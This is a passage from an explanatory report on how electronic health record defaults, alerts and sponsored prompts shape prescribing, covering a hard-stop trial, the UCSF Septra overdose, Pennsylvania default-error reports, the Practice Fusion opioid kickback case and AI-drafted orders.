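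*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all residents, to the hard stop or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. Clinicians in the hard-stop group saw a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could override the stop by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

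| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Clinicians reordered the drug 42.8% of the time with the hard stop and 86.5% of the time without it, so the hard stop cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar describe the hard-stop group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, which overstates the change because reordering was common. The ten-minute limit may also have made the hard stop look more effective than it was, because a pharmacist's call later in the day could have changed a clinician's mind.

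The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end. This looks like desensitization, which Ancker and colleagues did not find for reminders. It could also mean that clinicians had learned how to get exceptions, or that those who were easily persuaded had already stopped ordering the two drugs together.

The researchers planned a seven-month trial, but the university's ethics board ended it after about six months because four patients had not received drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. A review of their records found no infection or clot caused by the delays. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the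 hard stop would work that it did not want to deny it to the control group.

Alerts involved only 52 patients in the hard-stop group, so the delays affected about one in 13 of them. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody can say whether the benefits outweighed the harms. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason, such as HIV.

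Treatment delays ended the trial, but its main measure could not detect them. It counted every abandoned order as the desired response, even if the clinician had given up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. A hard stop that prescribers always obeyed would have scored 100% while delaying treatment for every patient who needed both drugs. The researchers learned of the delays only because the ethics board had required them to check for unintended effects each month.

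### Why clinicians keep defaults and dismiss alerts

Prescribers may keep defaults but dismiss warnings because these are usually the easiest responses. They could also be using judgment, since most defaults suit most patients and most alerts are irrelevant, so an expert who considered each one would usually do the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the effort stays the same but the merits of the default or alert change, or the reverse.

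The Sanford painkiller alert removed the drug unless the clinician chose to keep it, which took roughly the same effort for every patient. Yet clinicians kept the drug for 60% of patients with an earlier prescription and 4% of those without one, so effort alone can't explain the difference. A clinician might reasonably decide that a patient who has taken the drug without trouble can go on taking it. But that is not always good judgment, since the danger of these drugs grows with long use and high doses. Some clinicians may have kept the drug simply because they were renewing a prescription and didn't want to reconsider it.

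In Boston, prescribers overrode about 74% of opioid allergy alerts in which the drug exactly matched the allergy record and about 91% of those triggered by a related drug. This difference makes sense, because a patient who reacts to codeine can often take another opioid. But the severity of the earlier reaction barely mattered. Among exact matches, prescribers overrode 69.9% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 75% when it was not. Some of those records were probably wrong. Hospital prescribers told Topaz and colleagues that they were reluctant to correct allergy lists and saw doing so as the primary care doctor's job.

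Other evidence suggests that the extra effort deters prescribers. The hard stop in Philadelphia warned of the same interaction that pharmacists were already phoning about, so both groups had the same medical reason to change the order. Clinicians reordered the drug half as often when doing so meant a phone call. The stern wording may have contributed, since telling clinicians that an order is prohibited also strongly advises them against it. In Hokkaido, however, most physicians made the call. Extra effort seems to deter only prescribers who don't feel strongly about an order.

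Two trials that combined an alert with a preselected order show that the outcome depends on what happens if the clinician does nothing more. In the hospital trial of palliative care, an alert told physicians that a consultation would go ahead unless they canceled it, and they canceled fewer than 10%. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for primary care doctors whose patients had kidney disease and high blood pressure. It contained preselected orders for a blood pressure drug and a blood test, but the doctor had to accept the alert and then sign the orders separately. To close the alert without ordering anything, the doctor had to give a reason or ask for a reminder at the next visit.

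Doctors overrode this alert 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. They placed the order for the ticked blood test in 28.2% of cases and signed about a third of those orders, so only 9% of cases ended with a signed order. In hospital order sets, where one signature covers everything on the list, clinicians kept 59% of preticked platelet counts. Ticking a test in advance evidently has much less influence when clinicians must click several more times to order it.

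The two alerts also called for different actions. A palliative care consultation passes a difficult conversation to a specialist, while the kidney alert prompted doctors to start or change a drug as soon as they opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. Doctors most often overrode it because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is sensible because readings vary. One doctor asked in capital letters for the removal of an alert that prevented the visit from starting.

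Many of these doctors had not rejected the advice. In the full trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received care in line with its recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see it. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert, saw the patient, and then ordered the treatment in the usual way. An EHR log would record each dismissal as an override, so a high override rate can overstate how often clinicians disagree with a warning.

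Clinicians at Weill Cornell let about 94% of generic substitutions stand, even though each came after they had picked a brand. The fact that alerts also arrive after the prescriber has decided therefore does not by itself explain why they fail. The substitution kept the clinician's choice of treatment and required no response. An interaction warning suggests that the prescriber has made a mistake and leaves them to find an alternative, which takes more work and is harder to agree with.

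Judgment and effort therefore both seem to affect how prescribers respond to warnings, and their relative importance depends on how firmly the prescriber wants the order. A hospital could measure this by showing everyone the same warning and randomly varying whether keeping or removing the drug is preselected. If prescribers decide on the merits, the preselected response should make little difference. Experts would also have to review both accepted and overridden alerts to judge whether the version that stopped more orders stopped the right ones.

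Doctors who must respond to an alert containing preselected orders may also sign one by mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have done this with a blood pressure drug. In each case, the patient told the doctor about the error. One patient had noticed losartan, which they had never taken, on the summary of a recent visit.

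## A 38-fold antibiotic overdose and other errors from presets

In 2013, UCSF's children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all let the order through. Robert Wachter, who ran hospital medicine at UCSF, heard the details at a meeting about the causes and made the overdose the central case of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). According to *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), UCSF's chief executive approved publication, and the boy's mother let Wachter interview her and her son. The staff also agreed to take part under changed names, so there is a record of their thinking as well as their actions.

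### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare immune disorder and had come in for a colonoscopy. One of his regular drugs was Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial. Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, describes how the order went wrong:

1. A resident ordered Septra in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg).
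2. A pharmacist told her to change the order so that the dose would be 160 mg.
3. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the unit was still mg/kg.

The software then multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) gives the intended dose as a single 160 mg tablet, so the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg:

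| | Calculation | Total dose | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the resident meant | 160 mg | 160 mg | 1 |
| What the order said | 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg | 6,160 mg | 38.5 |

Accounts differ on why the unit was mg/kg. Salber writes that the software defaulted to the unit last used, while EyeWorld (2017) describes mg/kg as the default for children under 40 kg. Both could be right, since the boy was just under the cutoff. His first order would have opened in mg/kg, and the revised order could have kept that unit. EyeWorld also blames the pharmacist for entering the wrong dose, but it quotes Wachter describing the order returning to the pharmacy with a doctor's signature, which fits Salber's version better.

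For most small children, mg/kg is a sensible default because it makes the prescriber adjust the dose to the child's size. It is harder to check than a default number of tablets, though. A surgeon can see at a glance that 30 tablets is too many. The resident's screen showed 160, the number she had meant to type, beside the wrong unit, so rechecking the number would not have revealed the mistake.

The overdose also began with a correction. The pharmacist apparently wanted to round a weight-based dose to a whole tablet, which required the resident to reenter the dose. If the hospital had let pharmacists round doses themselves, the resident would not have typed 160 into a field set to mg/kg.

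### Why each check failed

The resident got a warning after she signed the order. In the passage EyeWorld quotes, Wachter explains that the resident had dozens of unfinished tasks and other sick children to see. She assumed the alert was as unimportant as the others and closed it. Wachter told Perna that the system produced two million alerts a month.

The design of such warnings may make this mistake more likely. Cheng-Kai Kao, medical director of informatics at the University of Chicago Medicine, told The Hospitalist that airlines often grade alerts by importance but the typical EHR does not. Without grading, a warning about a dose 38 times too high can look much like one about a dose slightly too high.

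The order then went to the pharmacist. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of a chapter from Wachter's book, explains that he had to approve every drug order for the hospital's pediatric patients before it reached a nurse. He should have been the person most likely to notice the error, because he had specified the correct dose himself, but his request may also have made the error harder to see. He had asked for 160, and the doctor's signed order contained 160. If he was checking only that the resident had made his correction, she appeared to have done so. The Hospitalist reports that the software flagged the dose at each step and that someone kept it each time.

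Next, a robot packed the tablets. UCSF had installed it in 2010 at a cost of $7 million to pick pills from shelves and seal them in barcoded packages. Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes Wachter as saying that the robot put 38½ tablets on half a dozen plastic rings and sent them to the boy's floor. The pharmacist told Wachter that pharmacists no longer checked the robot's work because the hospital had paid so much for the machine's accuracy.

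The robot packed exactly what the order specified. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) argues that a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets for one dose would probably have questioned the order. Counting by hand was officially just a way to fill the package, but it also gave someone a chance to notice an absurd quantity. The hospital lost that safeguard when it automated the counting.

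The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to the nurse, who had been in her job for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed the full dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. EyeWorld adds that she had only ever given the drug as a liquid or through a vein, so she didn't know how many tablets were usual. According to Salber, the boy's mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

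The boy took all the tablets, had a seizure and stopped breathing. He recovered, and Wachter told Perna the boy was lucky that Septra is not among the most dangerous drugs.

### Why three approvals were not three times as safe

Two of the safeguards could not have caught the error, because they tested only whether the tablets matched the order:

| Check | What it compared | Could it reveal the wrong unit? |
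|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | The order and a normal dose | Yes |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order and the patient's needs | Yes |
| Robot | The tablets and the order | No |
| Barcode scan | The tablets and the order | No |
| Nurse's judgment | The tablets and her experience | Yes |

The nurse took the barcode scan as confirmation that 38½ tablets was a safe dose, when it showed only that the tablets matched the order. Scanning helps when someone has put the wrong drug in the bin, but if the order itself is wrong, drugs that match it will still pass the scan.

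The other safeguards depended on people who trusted one another's work. Wachter told Perna that the nurse assumed an order must have passed through a robust safety system to reach her. The approvals she relied on involved less checking than she thought. Her assumption is usually sound, though, and a teaching hospital that treats rare diseases does give some patients unusual doses for good reasons.

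Suppose that 1,000 orders contain serious dosing errors and that three people check each order. Working alone, each person would catch 90% of the errors.

| How they check | Errors left after the first person | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three check as if alone | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| The second and third trust earlier approvals and catch 30% | 100 | 70 | 49 |
| The first also relies on the others and catches 60% | 400 | 280 | 196 |

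In the last row, three people let through nearly twice as many errors as one careful person working alone. The first person's reliance on the others does the most damage, because everyone afterward takes that person's approval as a sign that someone has checked the order. The published accounts don't establish that the UCSF resident relied on the pharmacist in this way, but anyone who knows that a specialist will review an order has a reason to check it less.

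Safety researchers often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. Wachter used this model to explain the overdose. Adding safeguards, as the model seems to recommend, works only if the new ones do not weaken those already in place.

Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same information. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a 17-month-old child whose weight was recorded as 25 kg, which led to a prescription for about twice the proper dose. The child's mother noticed the wrong weight and called to report it. If she hadn't, the record would probably have caused the same error in later prescriptions. The pharmacy would probably have received the same wrong weight, and a pharmacist who correctly recalculated the dose from it would have reached the same wrong answer.

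People also learn to trust a system that has been right before. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, asking whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for an AI's error if the AI was right the last 20 times. Twenty correct results in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that is wrong one time in ten would still produce such a run about 12% of the time.

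### What might have stopped the order

The wrong unit, the reentered dose and the dismissed alert were each a chance to prevent the overdose, but some sensible-sounding remedies would have failed. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes pediatric ordering software that warns clinicians when a dose is outside the permitted range and makes them retype it, on the theory that retyping takes more thought than clicking "OK". Retyping protects against typing errors, such as 1,600 for 160, but the UCSF resident had typed the number she intended and would probably have typed 160 again.

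A better test would have made her enter the total dose or the number of tablets, because she couldn't have entered either correctly without noticing the problem. The software could also have refused any single dose above a fixed maximum. The Philadelphia trial showed that a hard stop can delay treatment for patients who need an exception. But a maximum set far above normal doses would stop the worst errors and rarely interrupt anyone, since very few patients can need 38 times the usual dose of an antibiotic.

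Wachter emphasizes how staff work together as well as how the software behaves. He told Niraj Sehgal, a physician who interviewed him about the book, that a nurse with doubts would once have tapped the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be typing two floors away. The UCSF nurse could still have asked someone, but that meant interrupting a busy colleague, while scanning a barcode took a moment and seemed to resolve the doubt.

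### What hospitals in Pennsylvania reported

In the same year as the overdose, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of hospital errors, published an analysis of errors involving defaults. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, found 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 concerned default values in EHR software.

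Wrong times were the most common error, with 200 reports, followed by 71 wrong doses and 28 cases in which an automatic stop ended an order inappropriately. Default times cause errors because the right time for a dose depends on when the clinician places the order. For example, a 9 a.m. preset for a daily drug works well if the doctor orders it at 8 a.m., but the patient may wait 23 hours for the first dose if the doctor orders it at 10 a.m.

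Automatic stops carry a similar risk. The newborn unit that made antibiotic orders end after 48 hours reduced unnecessary treatment, but the same default would cut short a baby's treatment for a confirmed infection if nobody renewed the order. Clinicians can overlook an automatic stop more easily than a wrong dose because it takes effect days after they sign the order.

About half of the reports identified where the wrong value came from. Bernard, in *Are Computerized Physician Orders a Safety Risk?*, lists the main sources:

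| Source of the wrong value | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user did not change a default | 128 |
| The software replaced something the user had entered | 19 |
| The software filled in details the user had left blank | 16 |

In 19 cases, the software replaced the clinician's entry with the default, which the clinician had in effect opted out of. To catch the error, the clinician would have had to reread the finished order and remember what they had typed. Thinking more carefully about the right value would not have helped. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority therefore advised hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell their own entries from the software's. An EHR could make the difference visible by showing untouched defaults in a different color, which would also help the next person who reviews the order.

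Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values* mentions nine reports in which the default no longer matched clinical practice. A hospital that kept ordering chlorhexidine mouthwash automatically would have had the same problem.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients*, 97% of the reported errors caused no harm and four were harmful, including two that required hospitalization. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds EHR Errors Related to Default Values Could Affect Patient Safety* (2013) includes unsafe conditions in the remaining 3%, which presumably accounts for the other reports, about six.

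These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many orders with defaults the hospitals processed or how many errors went unreported. The total is about 37 reports a year for the state, almost certainly far below the true number of errors involving defaults. Staff can report only the errors they notice, and the keyword search would miss a report that said "wrong dose" without mentioning a default. At UCSF, a nurse filing a report that evening might well have described an overdose without knowing that a preset unit had caused it.

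The proportion that caused harm is unreliable too. Staff may mainly report errors that someone caught in time, or they may be more likely to report those that hurt a patient. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, analyzed 120 cases of death, serious injury or the risk of them connected to health technology between 2010 and mid-2013, according to The Hospitalist. About 80% involved the design of the interface, workflow and communication, or the clinical content and decision support. That figure covers much more than defaults, and it is no better than the Pennsylvania data for estimating how often errors happen.

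Wachter told Sehgal about a study that attributed 6% of roughly 100,000 reported medication errors to technology, which he said was probably an underestimate. If a doctor ignores an important warning after seeing 57 others that day, the report may attribute the error to the doctor, but Wachter would count it as a harm from the technology. By that standard, the dismissed alert at UCSF was partly a software failure, even though the software had correctly identified the overdose.

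### Dose errors in other hospitals

LAist's *Ten California hospitals fined by the state for jeopardizing patient safety* reports that a patient at Children's Hospital Los Angeles died in 2011 after receiving three times the maximum dose of an antifungal drug. Payers & Providers' *CDPH Fines 10 Hospitals $625,000* links the death to confusion over doses suggested by the ordering system. The state fined the hospital $50,000. This overdose was far smaller than the one at UCSF and would have looked less absurd in a package, so a colleague would have been less likely to notice that something was wrong.

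Presets and order forms should be compared with what they replaced. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says patients are far safer with computers than without them, since paper orders were often illegible. But new systems also bring new mistakes. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, a 2020 review, includes a British intensive care study in which overdose errors increased after electronic ordering arrived, some with the potential for serious harm. Another hospital recorded more mistakes in units and more duplicate orders.

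Epic, which makes UCSF's software, explains in an urgent safety notice, *CE Marked Medical Device* (2024), that the system can base a dose on a patient's actual weight, an ideal or adjusted weight, or one the clinician enters for that order. Anyone checking a weight-based order therefore needs to know which weight the software used, as well as whether the number and unit are right.

Doctors in Switzerland described similar problems in a survey published in January 2026, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*. Of the incidents they reported, 97 concerned ordering, warnings and related checks. One doctor complained that the standard screen accepted dangerously high doses for newborns, and another reported a mix-up between milligrams and milliliters. A third restarted a paused order for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, without realizing that a junior colleague had set the wrong dose,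 and the software gave no warning. The existing order worked much like a default, since the dose was already filled in and a colleague appeared to have approved it.

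## A decision-support prompt paid for by an opioid maker

The UCSF overdose and the Pennsylvania errors were accidents, but Practice Fusion, a records company, deliberately designed a prompt to increase a drug maker's opioid sales, and the drug maker paid for it.

Practice Fusion, based in San Francisco, gave its EHR to independent doctors for free and earned money from advertising and from drug companies that sponsored alerts. Roughly 30,000 practices used the software, according to *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, a 2020 report in the Los Angeles Times. The prompt ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. The first court papers called the sponsor "Pharma Co. X", but later charges named it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

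### What doctors saw

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes three linked alerts:

1. The first encouraged the clinician to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
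3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, the third called for a follow-up plan.

The clinician could fill in the plan from a drop-down menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. Another option was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Extended-release opioids deliver the drug slowly over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones.

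The menu had no preselected answer, so this was not a default. The software displayed a reminder about pain, prompted the user for a plan, and gave extended-release opioids the same prominence as the other treatments. In March 2016, four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain. But the third alert could appear for someone with two unrelated short-term problems, such as a sprained ankle in March and a toothache in May.

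### Who shaped the menu

Purdue's director of online marketing, who was not a physician, proposed an option for clinicians to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's account manager added extended-release opioids to the draft as a treatment, and its chief medical officer approved the change. Neither Practice Fusion employee had experience treating pain.

Purdue staff also asked for a menu based on the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. The article was about preventing opioid abuse and was not meant as a guide to treating chronic pain. The companies used its list of treatments but left out its safeguards, such as screening patients for addiction. They had earlier discussed a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, but dropped it.

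Employees at both companies read the CDC's advice while designing the prompt but did not follow it. Their contract nevertheless included promises to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products. Practice Fusion had estimated how much Purdue would earn from the prompt, but the account manager told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them in person.

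### What the companies admitted

Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken a kickback, an illegal payment for recommending products that federal health programs help to pay for. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies Relating To The*, a November 2020 announcement, Purdue's chairman admitted that one purpose of the prompt was to increase sales of its extended-release opioids. Other claims remained allegations:

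| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Purdue paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for a prompt meant to increase opioid sales | Admitted by both companies |
| Clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not | Admitted by Practice Fusion |
| The alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Practice Fusion took kickbacks for 13 other sponsored alerts | Alleged in a civil case, with no finding of liability |

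Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), prosecutors postponed the criminal case for three years and agreed to drop it if Practice Fusion kept to the terms. If the company broke them, it would also have to admit that the alerts had caused the additional prescriptions.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal* explains that the civil claims also included allegations that the company had obtained federal certification for its software dishonestly, so the total covers more than the pain prompt. Purdue agreed to a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, but most of its admitted crimes were unrelated to Practice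 Fusion.

### Did the prompt change prescribing?

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020) charging Practice Fusion, prosecutors claimed that the alerts increased opioid prescribing, based on the higher prescribing rate among clinicians who received them. That comparison is weak because the later alerts appeared for patients in pain. Clinicians who treat many such patients would have received more alerts and prescribed more opioids even if the alerts had no effect.

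Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. Practice Fusion was reporting to a paying client, and it had only compared prescribing before and after the alerts started.

In apparent contrast, a poster that the companies presented at a symposium reported that the share of care plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% to 20.2%, but the number of such plans may not have fallen. Clinicians who received the alerts completed thousands more care plans a month than those who did not. If the total number of plans rose by about 64%, the number with opioids would have stayed the same. The poster also did not report actual prescriptions.

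Purdue may not have wanted to know whether the prompt increased sales of its drugs. A second charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* against Purdue, alleges that the company changed the planned analysis so that it would not measure this. One of Purdue's physicians had raised concerns about the project's commercial purpose, and prosecutors say this physician changed the analysis but left the alerts as they were.

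Even if the prosecutors are right that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, that is at most about one for every 2,500 of the 230 million alerts. Many of the alerts were only prompts to enter a pain score, so the rate would have been higher for those with the treatment menu, but clinicians must still have passed over the opioid option in most cases.

The prompt could nevertheless have been a good investment for Purdue. Practice Fusion projected that it would bring 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional sales, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. At that rate, revenue from about 240 to 320 new patients would have matched what Purdue paid for the prompt. The alerts had reached 97,000 clinicians by the end of November 2016, so Purdue needed about one new patient for every 300 to 400 clinicians to bring in that much revenue.

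### Why clinicians were a weak safeguard

A high override rate doesn't show that the prompt was harmless, because a sponsor can profit from a prompt that clinicians almost always ignore. Clinicians could decline every suggestion, and they would have looked like careful reviewers by the usual measures of independence.

No clinician could have detected the bias from a single patient, because opioids are a reasonable treatment for some people in severe pain, and a doctor who chose them from the menu might have had a good reason. The prompt pushed prescribing slightly toward opioids across millions of visits, and only someone with access to all the prescribing data could have measured the effect. The companies had that data and a financial interest in the result.

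The menu named no brand or manufacturer. A doctor who knew that Purdue's marketing staff had helped write it could have given the opioid entry less weight, or asked what was missing. Without knowing this, a doctor would probably have assumed that medical experts had chosen the options. It is also harder to notice an omission, such as the missing addiction screening, than to reject a bad suggestion.

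Medical expertise gave some protection, since a doctor who knew the CDC's advice could have recognized that extended-release opioids should not be listed alongside first treatments. But expertise may not have been enough, because Practice Fusion reported some of the largest shifts toward these drugs in pain medicine, the specialty that should know them best. Sicker patients or changes unrelated to the prompt could also explain that pattern.

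Many doctors may have paid no attention to the prompt. Jamie Weisman, an Atlanta dermatologist who had used the software for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she did not recall seeing such an alert. She considered this kind of manipulation "almost inevitable" if for-profit companies could run health records without regulation.

### Who normally chooses the presets

A large hospital usually has more people between a drug company and the order form than a small practice does. A pharmacy and therapeutics committee, mainly physicians and pharmacists, decides which drugs the hospital stocks and often how staff should use them. Specialists in each department propose order sets, and the hospital's informatics staff build them. The staff rarely start from scratch, because record vendors supply sample order sets and other companies sell ready-made ones.

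These groups have legitimate goals besides treating the individual patient. Pharmacists may want fewer drug shortages or dosing errors, and finance staff may want cheaper drugs or shorter stays. Some of these goals also serve the patient, as with Penn's generic default, but others, such as the shorter stays the palliative care researchers hoped for, matter mainly to the hospital.

Conflicts of interest can enter at several points:

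- A vendor may accept money to include a product or write an alert.
- A committee member may have consulting income from a company whose drug is under review.
- A hospital may earn more from a preselected test, or save money by leaving it out.

A committee can guard against the first two by asking about outside payments and excluding people who have received them. The third is harder to manage because everyone on the committee works for the hospital that benefits. Independent doctors who used Practice Fusion's free software often had no committee, so they relied on the vendor to check its own sponsored content.

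The settlement was meant to add the missing review. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), an outside organization had to hire medical experts, with no financial connection to the sponsor, to check that each sponsored prompt was medically appropriate and commercially neutral. They would review the prompt before it reached any doctor, when they could examine its funding and design.

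Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had broken the agreement by not giving the first oversight organization enough access to information and witnesses, and by not replacing it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), the company paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an 11-week extension.

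### Whether hospitals may steer their doctors

The main defense of defaults is that a hospital can't avoid influencing its doctors. Someone has to decide whether a box starts ticked and which drug comes first in a list. Emergency departments that removed their default tablet counts found that even a blank field affects what doctors order. If every design influences doctors, the hospital might as well choose the one that helps most patients.

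The objection is that doctors are legally responsible for decisions that someone else has shaped without their knowledge, as with the Michigan tonsillectomy default. A doctor who doesn't know about a preset can't judge whether it suits the patient, and may later have to defend it as their own decision.

A hospital needs some starting arrangement, as the defense holds, but that doesn't justify hiding the reasons for it. Secrecy also seems unnecessary, judging by UCSF's announced cut in its opioid default. Hospitals do have a practical reason not to announce every preset, because an EHR contains thousands and a message about each would add to the interruptions that clinicians already dismiss. A short note beside the field, with the reason for the default and the date of its last review, would inform clinicians who wanted to know without interrupting the others.

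A hospital can also ask whether its doctors would object to a preset if they knew the reason for it. Most would probably accept a preset based on the amount that similar patients used. Practice Fusion's reason for its prompt was that a drug company expected to sell more opioids, and doctors who knew this would have stopped trusting the prompt.

### What federal rules require

The anti-kickback law used against Practice Fusion applies when a company pays for a recommendation, but not when a hospital chooses a default that helps its own budget. Two other sets of federal rules deal with the software itself.

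The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Congress exempted software for health professionals if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA explains how it applies this exemption, including to newer tools that use AI, and says developers should describe the software's purpose, logic and supporting evidence in plain language. The agency also relaxed its earlier position on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

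This condition would have only partly protected against the pain prompt. A doctor who looked up the journal article behind the menu would have found a real source for most of the treatments. The doctor would have discovered the problem only by noticing that opioids had been added and that the article's safeguards were missing. Reviewing the medical basis also does not reveal who paid for the software, and the exemption does not require developers to disclose that.

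Even before the pain prompt launched, federal rules required certified health record software to let users look up who had developed and funded a decision-support prompt based on medical evidence. But a doctor would have had to go looking for this information, and the sponsor's name alone would not have revealed that its marketing staff had edited the menu.

The federal health IT office extended these disclosures to predictive tools, including many that use AI, in a rule that took effect in stages from 2024. Vendors had to provide details such as a tool's funding source, development data and test results. But the rule guaranteed access only to a limited group of users whom the hospital or practice identified, so the people who selected a tool might see who funded it when the doctor using it did not.

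In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these "model card" requirements for AI as part of a broad reduction in certification rules that it said would lower the burden on developers. Few doctors would read a model card during a visit, so removing it might change little when they sign an order. Hospital committees would lose more, because they can use the information to compare products and question vendors before any doctor sees a recommendation.

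## Orders and messages drafted by AI for a clinician to approve

A hospital committee can review an opioid default before any doctor sees it, because the form opens with the same number for every patient. It can't do that for an order that an AI drafts during an appointment, after the patient has described the problem. The committee can test the software on sample cases and study the drafts afterward, but the clinician who signs a draft is usually the first person to read it.

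Clinicians who see the same default every day can learn where it goes wrong and get it changed, as those at Hershey did with the preselected platelet count. Errors in AI-generated drafts are more scattered. The software may draft 50 good prescriptions and then one for a drug the patient stopped taking last month, and no other clinician will see that mistake.

A draft that mentions the patient's last visit and kidney function also looks as if someone has considered the patient, whereas a preset of 12 tablets plainly wasn't chosen for them. If clinicians keep defaults partly because they read them as advice, they should find a tailored draft harder to reject than a preset.

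Tailoring can also make the proposal better. UCSF did some tailoring when it changed its painkiller box to start unticked for patients with a recorded contraindication. Better proposals can leave fewer errors even if clinicians check them less carefully. Suppose a fixed default is wrong for 30 patients in 100 and clinicians correct 20 of those orders, leaving 10 wrong. If a generated draft is wrong for 5 and clinicians correct 1, only 4 wrong orders remain, even though clinicians caught a fifth of the errors instead of two-thirds.

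### Suggestions learned from patient records

Researchers were testing patient-specific suggestions before language models could draft an order. In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave 34 physicians five simulated emergency cases and randomly varied whether the physicians had software that suggested orders based on patterns in earlier ones. Physicians placed more orders with the software (17.1 compared with 15.8) and took about as long as without it, 6.7 minutes per case.

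The recommender's lists included 59% of the relevant orders, compared with 41% for ordinary searches. Only 25% of its suggestions were relevant, though this was higher than the 17% for search results. Physicians therefore had to pick from mostly irrelevant suggestions, so the recommender was more like a better search page than a default. The additional orders may have been tests physicians would otherwise have forgotten, or tests nobody needed. Chiang and colleagues left the effect on patients to later studies.

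This kind of recommender learns what clinicians usually order, which may differ from what patients need. One trained on Hershey's records from the three months when the platelet count was preticked would have learned that a platelet count usually follows a transfusion. It might have kept suggesting the test after the hospital unticked the box.

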